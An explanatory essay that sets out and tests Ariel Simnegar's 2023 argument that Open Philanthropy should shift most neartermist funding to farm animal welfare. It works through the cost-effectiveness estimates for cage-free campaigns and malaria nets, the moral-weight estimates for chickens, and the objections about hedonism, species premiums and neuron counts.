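# Ariel Simnegar's "Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare"

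## What the post proposed and the budget it criticised

Effective altruism is a movement of donors, researchers and charity workers who try to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, then fund them or carry them out. Some members give mainly to prevent catastrophes that would damage the far future, which they call longtermist giving. Neartermist giving aims to help people and animals alive now or soon. Most of it goes to improving the health of very poor people and the treatment of farm animals.

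In November 2023 Ariel Simnegar published *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He argued that Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, had the balance between global health and animal welfare badly wrong. He asked it to raise farm animal welfare's share of its neartermist grants towards a majority over several years because, on his reading of the research, campaigns against cages for hens do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities.

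Simnegar was a quantitative trader, first at DRW and then as a managing partner of the crypto hedge fund AltX. He did not work for Open Philanthropy or in animal welfare. He describes himself as earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate from the salary.

### The grantmaker and its two programmes

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures has been its largest funder throughout. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion. In *The Story Behind Our New Name*, its staff say that for most of its history they worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good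 Ventures.

Open Phil's neartermist grants sat in one portfolio, Global Health and Wellbeing. In her reply to Simnegar, Emily Oehlsen, who led grantmaking for the portfolio, divided it into farm animal welfare and everything centred on humans. The human side included the global health charities that GiveWell ranks as its top charities for their cost-effectiveness. One of these is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The human side also included newer programmes in areas such as South Asian air quality, aid policy and medical research. The animal side relied heavily on corporate campaigns, in which activists press food companies to buy only from farms that meet a welfare standard, such as cage-free housing for hens.

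Holden Karnofsky explained why one funder might pay for both in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written while he was running Open Philanthropy. He opened with this pair. Some people think that chickens have essentially no moral significance compared with humans, while others think that chickens matter comparably, or at least 1 to 10% as much. A funder who cannot settle the disagreement can use worldview diversification, which in its simplest form means dividing the budget among several moral and empirical outlooks and spending each share according to one of them, instead of giving everything to the option that is best under a single outlook.

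A second reason for spreading money across causes is that each can have diminishing returns. Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification* gives the example that ten times as much money in a single field might do only twice as much good. Suppose that the first $10 million does one unit of good and $100 million does two. Average cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar by all the spending so far, has then fallen to a fifth of what it was. But the extra $90 million bought only one more unit, so each added dollar did about a ninth as much good as each of the first ones. Anyone deciding whether to move a budget needs to know the marginal cost-effectiveness, the good that the next dollar does, which can be low even when the average is high. This distinction recurs throughout the dispute.

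### What the 17% measures

Open Philanthropy did not publish the split that Simnegar criticised. Its annual reviews divided funding between Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks. A commenter on *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) complained that this review, like earlier ones, did not divide Global Health and Wellbeing into animal and human work. Simnegar therefore calculated the split from public grants data and posted his analysis as a notebook on GitHub. He reported that, on average, 17% of each year's neartermist funding went to animal welfare and 83% to other neartermist causes.

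An average of yearly shares weights every year equally, regardless of how much was spent. If a funder spent $50 million one year, with 30% going to animals, and $450 million the next, with 4% going to animals, the average of the yearly shares would be 17%, but animals would have received 6.6% of the total money. With different figures, the average could equally understate animals' share of the total. It also doesn't show whether the share rose or fell, since a rise from 10% to 24% gives the same 17% average as a fall from 24% to 10%.

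This matters for a grantmaker that grew quickly. At a research event recorded by Open Philanthropy (2017), Karnofsky said that 2016 was the first year giving had reached a high level, at over $100 million. He excluded gifts to GiveWell's top charities from that sum. This raises another uncertainty, because the animal share depends a good deal on whether those gifts count as part of the budget. The 17% is best read as a rough estimate. Simnegar's criticism requires only that animals received a clear minority of the money, which Oehlsen did not contest.

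### A gradual rise towards a majority

Despite the "most" in the title, Simnegar asked Open Philanthropy to scale up its animal welfare grants over several years "to approach a majority" of its neartermist grantmaking. He agreed that allocating a majority too early would substantially reduce the marginal cost-effectiveness of the animal grants. He did not want Open Philanthropy to go "all-in" on animals or close its human programmes, and he expected it to keep funding many other neartermist causes. The proposal did not cover the longtermist budget, which he cited only as a precedent, since Open Philanthropy had given most of its longtermist money to reducing risks from AI in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

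Simnegar did not say where the extra money would come from. If Open Phil keeps its neartermist total fixed, raising the animal share from 17% to 50% means roughly tripling the animal budget and cutting everything else by about 40%. If it leaves the human programmes uncut, the animal budget has to grow almost fivefold to match them, and the neartermist total has to grow by two-thirds. It is much easier to ask a funder for a gradual increase funded by growth than for one that requires cuts to programmes such as malaria nets.

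Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the research on animal welfare that Simnegar relied on, commented that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals, but said he did not know whether it should spend most of its neartermist money on them.

### The appeal to surveys

Simnegar first cited an opinion poll to support giving animals a majority of neartermist funding. In 2019 the organisers of the EA Leaders Forum, an annual meeting of senior people from effective altruist organisations, asked invitees what percentage of the community's resources each cause should receive over the next five years. Aaron Gertler (2019) published the answers in *EA Leaders Forum*. On average, respondents gave 10.7% to global health, 9.3% to farm animals and 3.5% to wild animals. The two animal categories total 12.8%, about 54% of the combined share for animals and global health. Simnegar concluded that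 the mean leader endorsed a majority for animals within neartermism.

The majority is narrow and depends on counting wild animals. Open Philanthropy's programme concerned farms, and respondents gave farm animals less than global health, at 46.5% of the two combined. Only 33 of the 56 people who received the survey responded. If all 33 answered this question, the 2.1-point lead would have disappeared if three of them had moved twelve points each from animals to global health. The survey's categories also do not match Open Philanthropy's budget well. Global health was the only human-centred neartermist cause listed, while Simnegar's 83% covered all neartermist funding except animal welfare. Some respondents wrote in other human causes, such as economic growth, mental health and scientific research.

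One of the organisers, answering criticism in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum*, said that the event "did skew longtermist" and that the attendees did not represent the wider community. The published list of attendees' employers includes two animal organisations but none devoted to global health, and GiveWell is absent. The largest group, six people, came from Open Philanthropy itself. Still, the gap between 17% and anything near half is large, and only a very lopsided sample would produce it by accident. The survey is decent evidence that these people wanted a bigger animal share than Open Philanthropy was giving, but weak evidence for a majority share.

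Later figures also show animals receiving less than effective altruists favoured. In surveys of the effective altruism community in 2023 and of its leaders in 2024, respondents wanted roughly 18 to 24% of all the movement's resources to go to animals, but about 7% of the money did in 2025. These percentages are shares of a total that includes longtermist causes, so they aren't directly comparable with Simnegar's 17%. Work on risks from AI also received less than respondents favoured, while global health received more than twice the share they favoured. Part of that surplus comes from people who give through GiveWell and have probably never filled in a survey about effective altruism.

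Donors also need not follow a survey when deciding how to spend. The money is theirs, and they never agreed to distribute it by vote. Many respondents have given little thought to how causes compare, so there is no particular reason to trust their average opinion. If a funder's budget differs greatly from what informed colleagues favor, the funder might reasonably recheck its reasoning, but it would still have to judge the causes on their merits.

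### The questions and the premises

Simnegar wanted Open Philanthropy to do that checking in public. In 2021 it had granted $315,500 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for work on how to weigh the welfare of different species, partly so that it could "prioritize across causes". He thought that the results favoured animals overwhelmingly, and he saw no sign of them in the grantmaker's plans for 2023. If its staff disagreed, he asked them to answer three questions:

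- How much weight does their theory of welfare give to pleasure and pain, as against other goods?
- Exactly how much more do they value a unit of a human's welfare than a unit of another animal's, purely because the human is human, and how do they arrive at the figure?
- How would their views have to change before they put animal welfare first among neartermist causes?

The first concerns hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Someone who rejects it may hold that friendship, love or knowledge also make a life better, and that humans can have far more of these than hens can. The second rests on a disagreement between unitarians, who hold that equal amounts of welfare count equally whatever the species, and hierarchicalists, who hold that human welfare counts for more because it is human. Simnegar suspected that only an extreme rejection of hedonism, an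 extreme hierarchicalism, or some mixture of the two could justify the existing budget.

The argument itself comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. A dollar spent on corporate campaigns improves far more animal life than a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities adds to human life.
2. A hen's welfare counts for enough, beside a human's, that the campaigns still do much more good per dollar once both gains are on one scale.
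3. A funder that finds so large a difference between two causes should move money towards the better one, even if it also believes in worldview diversification.
4. Therefore Open Philanthropy should raise animal welfare, over several years, towards a majority of its neartermist funding.

The first two premises combine into one ratio, the good that a dollar does for hens divided by the good that it does for people:

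$$R = \frac{h \times g \times m}{\ell}$$

Here *h* is the number of hen-years that a dollar improves, where a hen-year is one year of one hen's life moved from worse to better farm conditions. The variable *g* is the size of that improvement as a fraction of a full year of good hen life. In the denominator, *ℓ* is the number of human life-years (years of healthy human life) that the same dollar gains through a top charity. All three belong to premise 1, and evidence about farms, companies and clinics can in principle determine their values.

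Premise 2 gives the moral weight, *m*, which is how much a unit of an animal's life or welfare counts compared with a human's. Rethink Priorities estimated a narrower quantity, the welfare range, which is the difference between the best and worst states an animal can feel, as a fraction of the same difference in humans. Converting a welfare range into a moral weight requires further ethical assumptions, including hedonism and unitarianism. Simnegar's first two questions are about whether Open Philanthropy accepts those assumptions.

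Simnegar put *R* at around 1,000 for past campaigns, and at 100 if the next dollar does a tenth as much good as the average one. Much of his confidence came from the size of these estimates, since dividing either figure by ten, or even by fifty, leaves hens ahead. But because the terms of *R* are multiplied together, discounts to them multiply too. Three tenfold discounts, none of them outlandish alone, would cancel a thousandfold advantage, and two would cancel a hundredfold one. Simnegar acknowledged that milder views could combine in this way, but argued that they faced much the same objections as the extreme ones.

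Premise 3 is a different kind of claim, because the value of *R* alone doesn't determine how a funder should divide its money. A funder could accept an *R* of 1,000 and still reserve a fixed share of its budget for each outlook, because the outlook behind that number might be wrong.

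## How much good a dollar does in each cause

Simnegar's comparison goes back to a short calculation in Karnofsky's 2016 essay on worldview diversification, which *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* quotes near the start. Later estimates are calculated in much the same way, with some better numbers and some new guesses.

### Karnofsky's sum

Karnofsky took from GiveWell an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of life for about $100, which is 0.01 human life-years per dollar. He put corporate campaigns at more than 200 hens spared from cages per dollar, and supposed that each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better. Multiplying these gives the equivalent of 100 extra years of hen life per dollar:

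$$200 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 100$$

If a year of a hen's life counts as much as a year of a human's, the campaigns do 100 / 0.01 = 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If the human's year counts 10 to 100 times as much as the hen's, the ratio is still between 100 and 1,000.

Karnofsky's estimate that a dollar spares 200 hens two years of caging each, or 400 hen-years, was quick and probably too high. In a 2016 post, Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy assumed that campaigners had spent about $2.5 million and had brought the pledges forward by five years, and he got 250 hen-years per dollar. Karnofsky may have taken a figure already in hen-years and multiplied it by two. In explaining a grant to The Humane League, a campaigning charity, Open Philanthropy used the same spending and the same five years, which it admitted assuming "fairly arbitrarily", and got only 120 hen-years per dollar.

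The answer also depends on which spending is counted. When Bollard added the first $1.5 million of Open Philanthropy's own grants and up to $12.5 million for a 2008 ballot campaign in California and undercover investigations of egg farms, his estimate fell from 250 hen-years per dollar to 38. Using 38 instead of 400 lowers Karnofsky's ratio from 10,000 to 950.

### Šimčikas's count

Saulius Šimčikas (2019) made a much fuller count for Rethink Priorities in *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar spent*. He included every charity and country from 2005 to the end of 2018. He counted cage-free pledges, which cover laying hens, and broiler pledges, which commit companies to changes such as slower-growing breeds for chickens raised for meat. He measured in chicken-years because he counted both kinds of bird.

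For hens, he started from the number used by companies with pledges and subtracted those that would have lived outside cages anyway, because of state laws or existing practice. That left 240 to 390 million. He expected companies to move 48 to 84% of these birds, and the effect to last 4 to 36 years, with a mean of 15, before something else (a new law, say, or a bankruptcy) ended it. The campaigns and the investigations behind them cost $36 to $84 million. Taking the middle of each range, and his mean of 15 years, gives

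$$\frac{315 \text{ million} \times 0.66 \times 15}{\$60 \text{ million}} \approx 52$$

hen-years per dollar, close to the 54 from his full model. Broiler pledges came out at about 15 chicken-years per dollar. They covered 330 million to 1.3 billion birds a year, but a broiler lives only about six and a half weeks, and Šimčikas had very little idea whether companies would keep these promises. His range for follow-through ran from 1 to 94%, with a mean of 24%. For both kinds of campaign together, his central figure was 41 chicken-years per dollar, with a 90% interval of 9.6 to 120.

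The costs and flock sizes come from charities' accounts and company data, with guesses filling the gaps. The 15-year duration is closer to pure judgement. Bollard had assumed five years and called that conservative. Using five years would cut the estimate from 41 to about 14.

Follow-through on cage-free pledges was also a forecast in 2019, years before the main American deadlines. In June of that year, 66.7 million American hens, 19.8% of the flock, lived outside cages, up from under 17 million at the start of 2016. Companies needed 210 to 270 million cage-free hens by 2026 to keep every pledge, or 62 to 80% of the flock, but 31 egg producers in a survey predicted on average that 43% of eggs would be cage-free in 2025. Europe looked better, where only two of the 76 pledges already due showed no reported progress. Follow-through of 48%, the bottom of Šimčikas's range, would lower the hen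 figure by only about a quarter.

Šimčikas also left out the future cost of making companies comply. Compassion in World Farming, one of the campaigning charities, attributes half the cost of a pledge to follow-up, and including that would halve his estimate of 41. He also omitted some harms, such as farmers keeping old caged barns in use beside the new cage-free ones. As a stress test, he used pessimistic values for every hen input, assumed that the broiler campaigns had helped no birds at all, and added the cost of ballot measures and another $200 million for enforcement. He still got 1.25 hen-years per dollar. Even if each of those years is only 25% better, a dollar produces about 30 times as much extra hen life as human life. Premise 1 therefore looks secure for past spending, and this doesn't depend on how much hen life is worth.

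### Rebuilding the thousandfold figure

Simnegar never spelled out how he got from chicken-years to 1,000. Hamish McDoodles, a commenter, complained about this and rebuilt the sum himself:

$$R = \frac{41 \times 0.5 \times 0.332}{0.01} \approx 680$$

The 41 is Šimčikas's estimate, based partly on records and partly on forecasts. The 0.5 is the share of a hen's welfare that cages destroy, which McDoodles called "a totally made up number". The 0.332 is Rethink Priorities' median estimate of a chicken's welfare range, used here as a moral weight. The 0.01 assumes that a top charity saves a child for about $5,000 and that the child then lives another 50 years. This last input is based on the most measurement, since many good studies have tested how nets affect malaria.

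McDoodles's calculation has a small flaw. The figure of 41 includes broilers, so McDoodles applied a loss from cages to them even though broiler pledges have little to do with cages. Using Šimčikas's figure of 54 for hens alone raises the answer to about 900. Another commenter objected that McDoodles had treated an extra year of human life as if it moved someone from the worst possible state to the best. An ordinary year is presumably worth less than that, so correcting this would lower the estimated value of nets and raise the ratio.

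Simnegar took the 1,000 from Vasco Grilo's *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* (2023), in which Grilo tried to deal with both the made-up 0.5 and the value of an ordinary human year. Simnegar used the result to support a claim about cage-free campaigns, but it was calculated for broilers. Grilo began with only 15 chicken-years per dollar. To value them, he took the Welfare Footprint Project's estimates of how long broilers spend in four grades of pain and weighted each grade by how bad he took it to be. He treated excruciating pain as 1,000 times as bad as disabling pain, disabling pain as 100 times as bad as hurtful pain, and hurtful pain as 10 times as bad as annoying pain. On his scale, an average waking hour of human life is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad.

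With those weights, improving one broiler's life for a year is worth 2.1 years of average human life, even after multiplying by 0.332. A dollar improves fifteen such years, which is worth 31.5 years of human life. Grilo compared this with 0.0176 years per dollar for the cheapest top charity, which he assumed saves one life, counted as 61.7 years, for $3,500. The ratio is 1,790 (1,710 in an earlier version).

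The two estimates are within a factor of three of each other but rest on very different inputs. McDoodles counts nearly three times as many chicken-years as Grilo and values each one less than a tenth as much. Their rough agreement on "about 1,000" is therefore weak evidence for that number. Grilo's result also depends heavily on his pain weights. He acknowledged a critic's point that conventional broilers would have lives worth living on his model if disabling pain were 10 times as bad as hurtful pain, rather than 100 times.

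### How bad the bad case is

McDoodles got a range of 0.1 to 10,000 for his estimate by multiplying the 5th percentiles of his inputs together, and then the 95th percentiles. He said this was incorrect. If two inputs are independent, each has a 1 in 20 chance of falling to its 5th percentile or lower, but both do so only 1 time in 400. A result as low as the product of their 5th percentiles is therefore much less likely than 1 in 20. In Simnegar's simulation of normally distributed inputs, the 5th percentile of the product was about equal to the product of the inputs' 16th percentiles.

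The true lower end is therefore higher than McDoodles's, though perhaps not by much, because one input is far more uncertain than the rest. Rethink Priorities' 5th percentile for the chicken's welfare range is 0.002, which is 1/166 of its median, while Šimčikas's lower bound is about a quarter of his central figure. Multiplying those two low values, with the other inputs fixed, gives a ratio of about 1, and a rough correction for independence raises it to about 3. Campaigns therefore stay slightly ahead, and nearly all of the risk that they fall behind comes from the welfare range.

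### What the next dollar buys

Each of these ratios divides past successes by past spending. Oehlsen replied that Open Philanthropy judged the next farm animal grant to be about a fifth as cost-effective as Šimčikas's average, because it had covered many of the strongest opportunities in the seven years since Karnofsky's calculation. A fifth of Šimčikas's 41 chicken-years per dollar is 8.2. The same adjustment lowers McDoodles's 680 to about 136, and his corrected bad case from 3 to below 1.

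She also calculated that, under the thousandfold claim, 0.85 chicken-years on reformed rather than unreformed farms are worth as much as one year of human life. The one-fifth figure gives roughly the same result. If nets save a year of human life for $100 and chicken campaigns do 1,000 times as much good per dollar, then ten cents spent on the campaigns does as much good as $100 spent on nets. At 8.2 chicken-years per dollar, ten cents buys 0.82 chicken-years.

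Most people will find Oehlsen's version of the comparison absurd, but Simnegar didn't quite claim it. His multiplier of 1,000 was for past spending, not for the next dollar. At the past average, ten cents bought 4.1 chicken-years, so he was treating about four chicken-years as equal to one human life-year. McDoodles's inputs imply six. Oehlsen's version is fairer as a criticism of Grilo, whose figure of 2.1 implies that less than half a chicken-year equals one human life-year.

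Grilo's later estimates were much lower. In *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* (2024), he adopted Oehlsen's one-fifth, cut his weight on disabling pain to a tenth of its earlier value and estimated hens separately. He also accounted for slower-growing broilers taking 56 days instead of about 45 to reach the same weight, which means more birds are alive at any time. He estimated that broiler campaigns were 168 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and cage-free campaigns 462 times as cost-effective if the hens would otherwise live in conventional cages. He still weighted excruciating pain so heavily that less than a second of it offsets a day of very happy life.

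| Estimate | Chicken-years improved per dollar | Value of each, in human life-years | Human life-years per dollar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky 2016, counting hens and humans equally | 400 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| McDoodles 2023 | 41 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 680 |
| Grilo 2023, broilers | 15 | 2.10 | 0.0176 | 1,790 |
| Grilo 2024, broilers | 3 | 0.56 | 0.0099 | 168 |
| Grilo 2024, hens | 10.8 | 0.42 | 0.0099 | 462 |

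The number of chicken-years per dollar has fallen a lot since 2016. The value assigned to each one has fluctuated because nobody has measured it.

Newer evidence on chickens helped per dollar is patchy. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Animal Welfare Observatory*, a review of one campaigning charity and its plans for 2026 and 2027, estimates that the charity's work helps about 48 broilers or eight hens per dollar. At the lifespans Šimčikas used, that is roughly 6 chicken-years for broilers and 10 for hens, close to Oehlsen's 8.2. The evaluator calls its estimates highly uncertain, and it recommends this charity, so a typical one may do worse. But Šimčikas later made a more detailed estimate, which he could not publish, of 65 chicken-years per dollar for 2019 and 2020. That is a clear fall from his figure for 2016 to 2018, which was about 2.5 times as high, but it is still eight times what Oehlsen's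 fraction implies for the next grant.

The cost of saving a human life has changed little by comparison. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives an average of $5,500 per life saved for the money GiveWell directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024. For vitamin A supplements, GiveWell has estimated $3,500. If each life saved means 50 more years of life, these figures equal $110 and $70 per life-year, and McDoodles's ratio for the next dollar is about 150 and 95, respectively.

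### Whether the programme could grow

Simnegar wanted animal welfare funding to grow far beyond the next grant, and counted on a gradual increase to keep returns from collapsing. He also cited Amanda Hungerford, a program officer on Open Philanthropy's animal team, who said the team had to turn down projects that would probably do a lot of good because it lacked money. For larger sums, he pointed to proposals for very big new animal projects. He argued that these would do more good per dollar than global health even if they did only a tenth as much as the chicken campaigns.

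Fischer was less sure. He wrote that some ways of helping people, such as GiveDirectly's cash transfers to poor households, can absorb huge sums at a nearly constant return, while returns on animal spending might "drop precipitously". He said he had "no idea" whether there were good ways to spend another $100 million on animals at that time.

One reason for his doubt is that cage-free housing was an unusually good demand to make of companies. As Šimčikas noted, it is cheap, easy for the public to understand and easy to check, and there may not be many others like it. Another is that people in countries such as India and Mexico buy most of their eggs in informal markets, where campaigners have no supermarket chain to pressure. A commenter on Simnegar's follow-up post, *The Marginal $100m Would Be Far Better Spent on Animal Welfare* (2024), argued that small campaigning groups look so effective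 partly because they go for quick wins. The commenter added that as these groups grow, they run out of willing companies and may provoke the meat industry into fighting back, so extra money could even do harm. Nets also have diminishing returns, as money moves to places with less malaria, but those are much easier to predict.

Open Philanthropy had considered weaker returns as early as 2016, when it gave $1 million to the charity Mercy For Animals. It calculated that if the money won over only one major grocer in two years, the grant would still spare hens 25 years of caging per dollar. That would have been a good result, though it is a tenth of Bollard's average from the same year.

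How far returns can fall before the case fails depends on a chicken's moral weight. On McDoodles's inputs, which set that weight at 0.332, a dollar spent on chickens does as much good as a dollar spent on nets if it improves 0.06 chicken-years. At 8.2 chicken-years per dollar, the next grant would achieve more than a hundred times that, so even a steep decline in returns would leave room for years of growth. If the moral weight is a hundredth of 0.332, a dollar has to improve 6 chicken-years to match nets, and a modest fall in returns would put nets ahead.

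## How a hen's suffering weighs against a human's

Simnegar, Grilo and McDoodles all used 0.332 as the weight of a chicken's welfare relative to a human's. The figure comes from Rethink Priorities, where a team of philosophers, animal scientists and a vet worked from May 2021 to October 2022 on welfare ranges for eleven farmed species.

### What Rethink Priorities estimated

Nobody can measure directly how intense a hen's pain is, so the team looked for indirect evidence. They started from theories that pleasure and pain evolved to teach an animal which actions to repeat, or to let it compare unlike things, such as food and safety, on one scale. If those theories are right, an animal that learns and decides in more complex ways may also have a wider range of feelings. The team listed over 100 traits that might indicate a wider range and searched the literature for evidence of each trait in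 each species. One trait was reversal learning, the ability to drop a response that used to earn a reward and switch to another.

The researchers turned their findings into numbers with several models, discarded some and combined the rest by simulation. They adjusted for the chance that a species feels nothing, and for the possibility that some animals have more experiences per second than humans. For chickens they got a median of 0.332, with a 90% interval from 0.002 to 0.869. The median was 0.515 for pigs and 0.031 for shrimp.

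On the median estimate, a chicken's strongest feelings are about a third as intense as a human's. People live far longer than chickens, so this doesn't make three chickens worth one person. But cage-free campaigns change how hens feel from day to day, so the right comparison for them is intensity at a given moment. Suppose that a caged hen is halfway between neutral and the worst state she can feel, and that a hen in a cage-free barn is only a quarter of the way there. If good and bad feelings range equally far from neutral in both species, each hen-year of reform is worth 0.25 × 0.332, or about 0.08 human life-years. Rethink Priorities used those two positions only as an illustration. If cages destroy half of a hen's welfare, as McDoodles guesses, the reform is worth twice as much.

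The scoring was crude because Rethink Priorities marked most traits as present or absent, so a hen minding her chicks and a human raising a child both count as parental care. This probably inflates the animals' scores, but the team worried that grading such traits by degree would introduce the graders' bias towards humans. In the other direction, it counted missing evidence against the animals. Bees scored higher than salmon, which the researchers themselves found implausible but had no principled way to correct.

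In a comment on *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Fischer called the point estimates "really just placeholders in the face of deep uncertainty". He wished the team had led instead with a looser conclusion, that the farmed vertebrates it studied are probably within a factor of ten of humans. Rethink Priorities gave that conclusion only a 65% chance of being true, even assuming hedonism and sentience. Someone who accepts it could still use 0.1 for chickens instead of 0.332, which would cut the campaigns' estimated advantage by 70%.

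In 2024 the project became a book, *Weighing Animal Welfare*. Fischer explained in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method had stayed the same, and he stood by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than human ones. The book's combined estimate gives 60% of the weight to a simple count of traits, 30% to a model based on the nervous system and 10% to the assumption that all species are equal. The average for chickens is about 0.4, slightly above the old median. The 60/30/10 split reflects the contributors' judgement about which method is most reliable, and they accept that others could reasonably choose differently.

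### Open Philanthropy's lower weights

Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote Open Philanthropy's 2017 report on which beings are conscious and matter morally, had already made much rougher guesses in 2018. He put a chicken-year at between 0.00005 and 10 human life-years, with 80% confidence. The top of that interval is 200,000 times the bottom, compared with 434 times for Rethink Priorities' interval. The two aren't strictly comparable, since Muehlhauser was guessing at moral weight and Rethink Priorities at welfare range, a narrower concept.

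With McDoodles's cost inputs, campaigns do 2,050 times as much good per dollar as nets before weighting for species. Applying Muehlhauser's interval for that weight gives a range from nets being ten times better to campaigns being about 20,000 times better, which is too wide to guide a budget.

Oehlsen replied to Simnegar that Open Philanthropy did not use Rethink Priorities' moral weights, but lower ones based partly on Muehlhauser's work. She declined to give the figures, but put the gap in cost-effectiveness between the next animal grant and the next human one within one order of magnitude, compared with the three Simnegar had claimed. Oehlsen's discount for marginal returns explains only a fivefold difference, so her other assumptions must explain at least another twentyfold. If all of that came from the moral weight, Open Phil's figure for a chicken would be 0.017 or less. Some of it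 probably came from elsewhere, since Oehlsen also cited the question of whether suffering is worse than happiness is good as a factor.

### If pleasure and pain are only part of welfare

The low weights may come partly from rejecting hedonism. Alexander Berger, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, had said he did not find hedonism very compelling. If goods that hens cannot have also count, the full human range is wider than the human range of pleasure and pain, so the hen's range is a smaller fraction of it. For example, if pleasure and pain make up a tenth of the human range and all of the hen's, the hen's weight falls from 0.332 to 0.033.

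To cancel a thousandfold advantage in this way, pleasure and pain would have to make up only 0.1% of the human range. Simnegar cited studies of patients to show that people care about pain far more than that:

- Extreme pain or discomfort lowers health-related quality of life by 41%.
- Nerve damage lowers it by 39% when diabetes is the cause, and by 85% after failed back surgery.
- Patients with chronic muscle and joint pain would accept a one-in-five chance of dying for a four-in-five chance of a cure. Anyone who takes that gamble values life with the pain at no more than 80% of life without it.

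Simnegar added a thought experiment in which hundreds of people drown in lava while one person enjoys extraordinary love and knowledge. Someone who gives non-hedonic goods a thousand times the weight of pain would have to call that world good on balance. He also cited a poll in which most effective altruists said they would give up years of extreme good to avoid one day in the lava.

This argument is convincing against 0.1%, and probably against 1%, but much less convincing against 10%. A person whose back surgery failed may have lost a job and some friends as well as comfort, so part of that 85% is a loss of non-hedonic goods. The lava example is also weaker against 10%, because at a tenfold weighting one person's happiness in love offsets the agony of a handful of people instead of hundreds.

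Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism should lower its animal estimates by about two-thirds, and Fischer put the reduction at less than tenfold. The reduction might be smaller still if, as Simnegar suggested, non-hedonic theories also count in the hen's favour, since a hen presumably has a strong preference not to be in agony.

### Whether being human earns a premium

Simnegar challenged hierarchicalism by asking which human trait could make a person's suffering matter a thousand times more than a hen's equal suffering. He argued that it can't be intelligence, since infants are not much cleverer than adult chickens. Nor can it be the potential for intelligence, since a terminally ill child may never become cleverer, and nobody thinks that child's pain matters a thousand times less. He also rejected language and creativity, since people who lack them don't count for less. Finally,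 he rejected species membership, because it would imply that discovering Danes descended from a different hominid would make their suffering nearly worthless.

Open Philanthropy spends heavily on strangers abroad, so it would be awkward for it to defend the premium on human suffering by saying that people owe special concern to their own kind, much as parents do to their children. That defense could work without naming a trait that justifies the premium. But as a commenter pointed out, if Open Philanthropy followed the partiality people show in practice, it would have to discount foreigners too.

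The trait argument doesn't depend on the size of the premium, so if it rules out a factor of 1,000, it also rules out a factor of 10, and perhaps even 2. But someone who rejects the argument has no obvious way to decide how large the premium should be. Many people will feel certain that a child matters much more than a hen, whatever traits they share. Simnegar felt this too, but replied that effective altruists had already overruled equally strong intuitions, such as the feeling that a child drowning nearby matters more than distant children whom a donation could save.

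### Moderate discounts together

With a ratio of 1,000, campaigns are still ten times as cost-effective if pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters, or if we multiply the weight given to humans by 100. Simnegar replies that the same objections apply to combinations of milder views. This is too quick, because the evidence about pain is much weaker against the view that pleasure and pain are 10% of what matters than against the view that they are 0.1%.

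Take the thousandfold estimate and apply Oehlsen's one-fifth for the next dollar, a 10% share for pleasure and pain, and a tenfold premium for humans:

$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{5} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{10} = 2$$

Applying any one of these discounts leaves campaigns at least 100 times as cost-effective as nets. Applying all of them leaves campaigns ahead by an amount well within the error of the inputs. If the chicken's welfare range were also lowered from 0.332 to 0.1, campaigns would be only 0.6 times as cost-effective as nets.

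Still, a person has to accept a lot to get an answer that low. The 10% share is the lowest figure Fischer thought reasonable, and replacing it with Rethink Priorities' two-thirds reduction raises the answer from 2 to nearly 7. Without the human premium, the answer is 20. So moderate views can justify the existing budget, but only if they all lower the answer.

### Counting neurons

Some critics would replace the whole exercise with a neuron count. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and chickens about 221 million, so a human has about 389 times as many. The chicken figure is for the red junglefowl, a wild relative, as the blog post *How is brain mass distributed among* (2013) notes. *Vertebrate neuron counts* (2023), a supplement to the book *What We Owe the Future*, argues that intelligence may be a reasonable proxy for how much concern an animal merits, and that experts consider neuron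 count the best available proxy for intelligence. McDoodles liked the method because it is simple, and because valuing a human life-year at about 300 chicken-years sounded right to him.

Michael St. Jules, formerly of Rethink Priorities, used to defend neuron counts. He now thinks they are useful mainly as a clue to what an animal can do, and that most of what humans can do has little to do with how much pain hurts. He asked what humans have that would make excruciating pain hundreds of times worse for them than for a hen, if a hen can feel it. Another commenter suggested self-awareness. St. Jules replied that intense pain takes over a person's attention and leaves little for reflection.

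Fischer added that extra neurons might make pain duller, because a more intelligent animal has other ways to avoid danger and so needs less intense pain. Both this idea and the idea that pain grows in proportion to the number of neurons are speculative. Simnegar's point about infants also counts against the argument from intelligence.

Even so, neuron counts are a useful test because they are so much harsher on chickens. Nobody in the dispute published the following sum, which simply puts the neuron ratio into McDoodles's cost inputs:

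$$\frac{2{,}050}{389} \approx 5.3$$

At average returns, chicken welfare campaigns do about five times as much good per dollar as bed nets. If the next dollar spent on campaigns brings only one-fifth of the average return, the ratio falls to 1.05, so that dollar does about as much good as one spent on nets. Using neuron counts, the commenter McDoodles first calculated a ratio of 0.7, which favored nets, but he had misplaced a decimal point. When another commenter corrected the figure to 7, he conceded that animals still came out ahead, though he thought the estimates were too shaky to justify moving huge sums.

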